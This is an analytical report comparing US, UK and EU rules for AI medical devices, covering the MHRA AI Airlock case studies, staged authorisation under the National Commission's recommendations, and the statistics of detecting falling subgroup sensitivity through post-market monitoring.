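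The FDA has finished its guidance on predetermined change control plans (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). In its original submission, a manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. It can then make those changes without a new submission. Such a plan could let a manufacturer reset a decision threshold soon after a scanner upgrade, and could require sensitivity to stay above a minimum in each subgroup. A plan that sets only an overall minimum would let the manufacturer raise average sensitivity while lowering it in a subgroup.

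Generative AI is harder to fit into this system, because a model that can write about anything has no fixed set of outputs to test and often no earlier device to compare it with. The FDA's outside advisers discussed generative AI products for mental health in November 2025. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance on clinical decision support and widened the range of software it does not intend to regulate as a device. The argument for this is that doctors get useful tools sooner and can judge the advice for themselves. The argument against it is that doctors often fail to correct wrong advice, and that companies whose software is not regulated as a device need not show a regulator any metrics. Epic's sepsis alert and the care-management score both spread without FDA authorisation.

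### Two sets of rules in the United Kingdom

The English safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use their software, are based on hazards. A clinician with safety training oversees a log of each hazard, its causes, the severity and likelihood of harm, and the controls. The manufacturer then presents its argument that the software is safe in a safety case, and the organisation using the software does the same for its own setting. Neither standard prescribes a performance metric or a subgroup result. A log could therefore list "radiologist reviews the image" as the control for a missed cancer without giving a figure for how often that review catches one.

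The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces UK medical device law, which requires manufacturers to show that a device performs as intended and that its risks are acceptable. The UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* explains that these general requirements cover bias and poor performance in new settings, and that more specific guidance will follow. Manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class, without outside review.

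A manufacturer could meet both sets of rules separately, with a thorough hazard log and a good AUC, without arguing that the AUC is evidence about the hazards. A careful manufacturer will connect the two sets of documents.

### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA works with companies through its AI Airlock programme to try out the rules on real products. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products studied between April 2025 and March 2026.

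One of them, TORTUS, writes notes from recorded consultations. Its developers tested two safety mechanisms in a simulated setting and then on real consultations. A filter that removes invented content worked in both. A second mechanism, meant to stop people from manipulating the model, greatly reduced out-of-scope content in simulation. That result was accurate, but the mechanism had no significant effect in the clinic, where nobody was trying to manipulate the model. Even without manipulation, about 39% of real notes showed signs of out-of-scope content when the safety mechanisms were absent, and 20% when they were present.

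TORTUS's high precision also raised a concern. In real use it was 0.989, so about one in 90 outputs was wrong, and workshop participants expected clinicians to check the notes less carefully as they came to trust them. The MHRA therefore advises against treating human oversight as a fixed safeguard. Hospitals could look for declining attention by tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing each note and how much they edit it. These signs are indirect, since clinicians may also edit less because the notes have improved.

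Two products that analyse tissue samples illustrate weaknesses in the usual metrics. Octopath detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. A test that used the pathologists' count as the reference answer would count even the real ones as false alarms. PANProfiler's developers proposed reporting how often their product gives a definite result. This matters because a product can raise its reported sensitivity by giving no result for difficult cases. If it gives no result for 20 of 100 cancers and finds 76 of the other 80, its reported sensitivity is 95%, but it has found only 76% of the cancers.

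The MHRA advises that thresholds should reflect clinical importance as well as statistical significance. With a million cancers, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 89.9% is statistically detectable but hardly matters to a hospital. In a rare disease, a product that finds seven of ten patients instead of nine may have become much worse, or the difference may be due to chance. The developers of Eye2Gene, which helps to diagnose inherited eye diseases, face this problem of small numbers, and even genetic tests cannot settle the correct answer for many of their patients. DeepX, which assesses skin lesions, could perform acceptably on average but still fail on some skin tones.

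DeepX also illustrated why regulators cannot judge a change by how much it alters the software. If a hospital stops having clinicians confirm each result, the model and its metrics stay the same, but nobody is left to catch the model's errors.

These findings come from companies' own case studies and from workshops, and seven products are a small sample. They are more useful as warnings about what to test than as estimates of how often things go wrong.

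### The National Commission's staged authorisation

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Under its recommendations of 10 September 2026, developers would gather much of the evidence after a product enters use. UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the main proposal to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and tight restrictions, and gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in practice. Regulators would then require continuous monitoring for as long as it stayed in use.

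HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants regulators to treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. The Commission also wants a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, fines for those that break the law, and more oversight of some products that manufacturers now self-declare as Class I. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals would state who is responsible for each risk control.

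The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation on classification in 2027. A timetable for the whole programme is due by spring 2027.

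Under staged authorisation, a regulator could require evidence of what happens to patients before allowing wide use. Clearance based on comparison with an existing device rarely provides such evidence. The value of staged authorisation will depend on what evidence is required for a product to move up a stage, and which patients that evidence must cover. The Commission suggests starting in hospitals that can demonstrate they are ready for AI. These hospitals probably have better data systems and more specialist staff than average, so a product that is safe there could still be dangerous in a hospital with neither.

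### The European Union's device rules and AI Act

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an outside body must review most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers must manage risks throughout the product's life and show a clinical benefit. The Regulation defines this benefit as a measurable outcome relevant to patients, but it includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so good diagnostic accuracy can be enough to show a benefit. Manufacturers must also collect evidence after the product goes on sale and update their safety reports.

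The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need outside review. The data used to train and test a system must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it is for. Developers must test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Its instructions must state its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. The testing duty is part of the Act's risk management rules, so the Act comes closer than the other regimes to requiring a metric that addresses a risk. But it sets no minimum figures and requires no evidence of patient outcomes.

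These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise the device rules would stop the duties from applying directly to medical devices.

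| Rules | Performance metric | Subgroup result | Link to hazards | Patient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance by comparison | Usually | No general rule | Risk analysis, but no metric for each hazard | No |
| FDA draft guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Risk assessment recommended | Not generally |
| UK device law | Evidence of performance, with no set metric | Only through general duties | Risks must be acceptable | Not generally |
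| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | No | No | Yes | No |
| EU device rules | Evidence of performance, with no set metric | Only through general duties | Risk management | Clinical benefit, which can be diagnostic |
| EU AI Act, once in force for devices | Yes, with thresholds set in advance | When appropriate | Testing is part of risk management | No |

### Moving the evidence to after approval

There are good reasons to collect more evidence after approval. Tests beforehand cannot reproduce every scanner, workflow and kind of user, as TORTUS's experience showed. Patients also miss out on a useful product while its maker runs a long trial. For rare diseases, there may never be enough patients to establish in advance whether a product is safe.

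Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies gather evidence both before and after approval. Companies would first test a device on varied past data and report the results by demographic group. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study of at least 500 people. Afterwards, they would run a trial of at least 2,000 people that measured patient outcomes, including in subgroups chosen in advance.

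This would be a large improvement, but 2,000 people are too few to reliably detect increases in many harmful outcomes. If 5% of patients normally suffer the outcome and half of the participants get the device, the trial has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 8%. In a subgroup with a tenth of the participants, the rate would have to rise to about 17% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

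Monitoring also needs money and staff. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reports that government advisers had asked for long-term funding for the MHRA, and that the government accepted this only "in principle". A rule that requires monitoring without funding it may lead to written plans but little monitoring. Hospitals would have to do much of the work, because they hold most of the information about what happened to patients. When the Commission published its recommendations, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, its research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

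Even well-funded monitoring takes time to detect a problem, and takes longest in small groups. Suppose a hospital sees 20 patients a month with a disease, one of them from a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients. The table shows roughly how long the hospital would need to collect data to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the model's sensitivity, using a single test with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

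| What goes wrong | Figure monitored | Cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% for everyone | Overall sensitivity | 70 | 3.5 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% in the subgroup | Subgroup sensitivity | 70 from the subgroup | Nearly 6 years |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% in the subgroup only | Overall sensitivity, which falls to 88% | 1,500 | About 6 years |
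| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% in the subgroup only | Subgroup sensitivity | 8 from the subgroup | 8 months |

The last two rows describe the same failure. A hospital that monitored only the average would take about six years to notice it, after the model had missed about 30 extra patients in the subgroup. If the hospital split its results by subgroup, it could find the problem in eight months, after about three extra misses. Splitting the results at one hospital is not enough to detect a smaller fall in sensitivity.

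Pooling results from fifty such hospitals would help, because together they would see 70 patients from the subgroup in about six weeks. But a failure at one hospital can go unnoticed in a pooled figure, so a national monitoring system would have to examine results by site and equipment as well as by type of patient.

These times also assume that the hospital soon learns which patients the model missed. In breast screening, it may not find out until a woman develops symptoms up to three years later. Rules in Great Britain have required more active monitoring since June 2025, but the MHRA notes that they still assume changes in performance are distinct and detectable, and that incidents usually trigger action. A model that gradually misses more patients in one group may never cause an incident that anyone connects with the software.

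Hospitals can see immediately what share of patients the model flags, and a sudden change in that share on one scanner or in one age group is a reason to investigate. This check would detect many threshold problems within weeks, but it would miss a model that flags as many patients as before and flags the wrong ones.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing before approval when an error could kill and the group at risk is small. A regulator could reasonably authorise a product in stages if the manufacturer had already tested it for the most serious hazards, including in the patients most exposed to them. Where a group is too small to test beforehand, the hospital should keep that group's existing care until enough results accumulate, even if this reduces the savings from the product. The regulator could also make funded monitoring a condition of authorisation, with limits agreed in advance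 at which the hospital must stop using the product.
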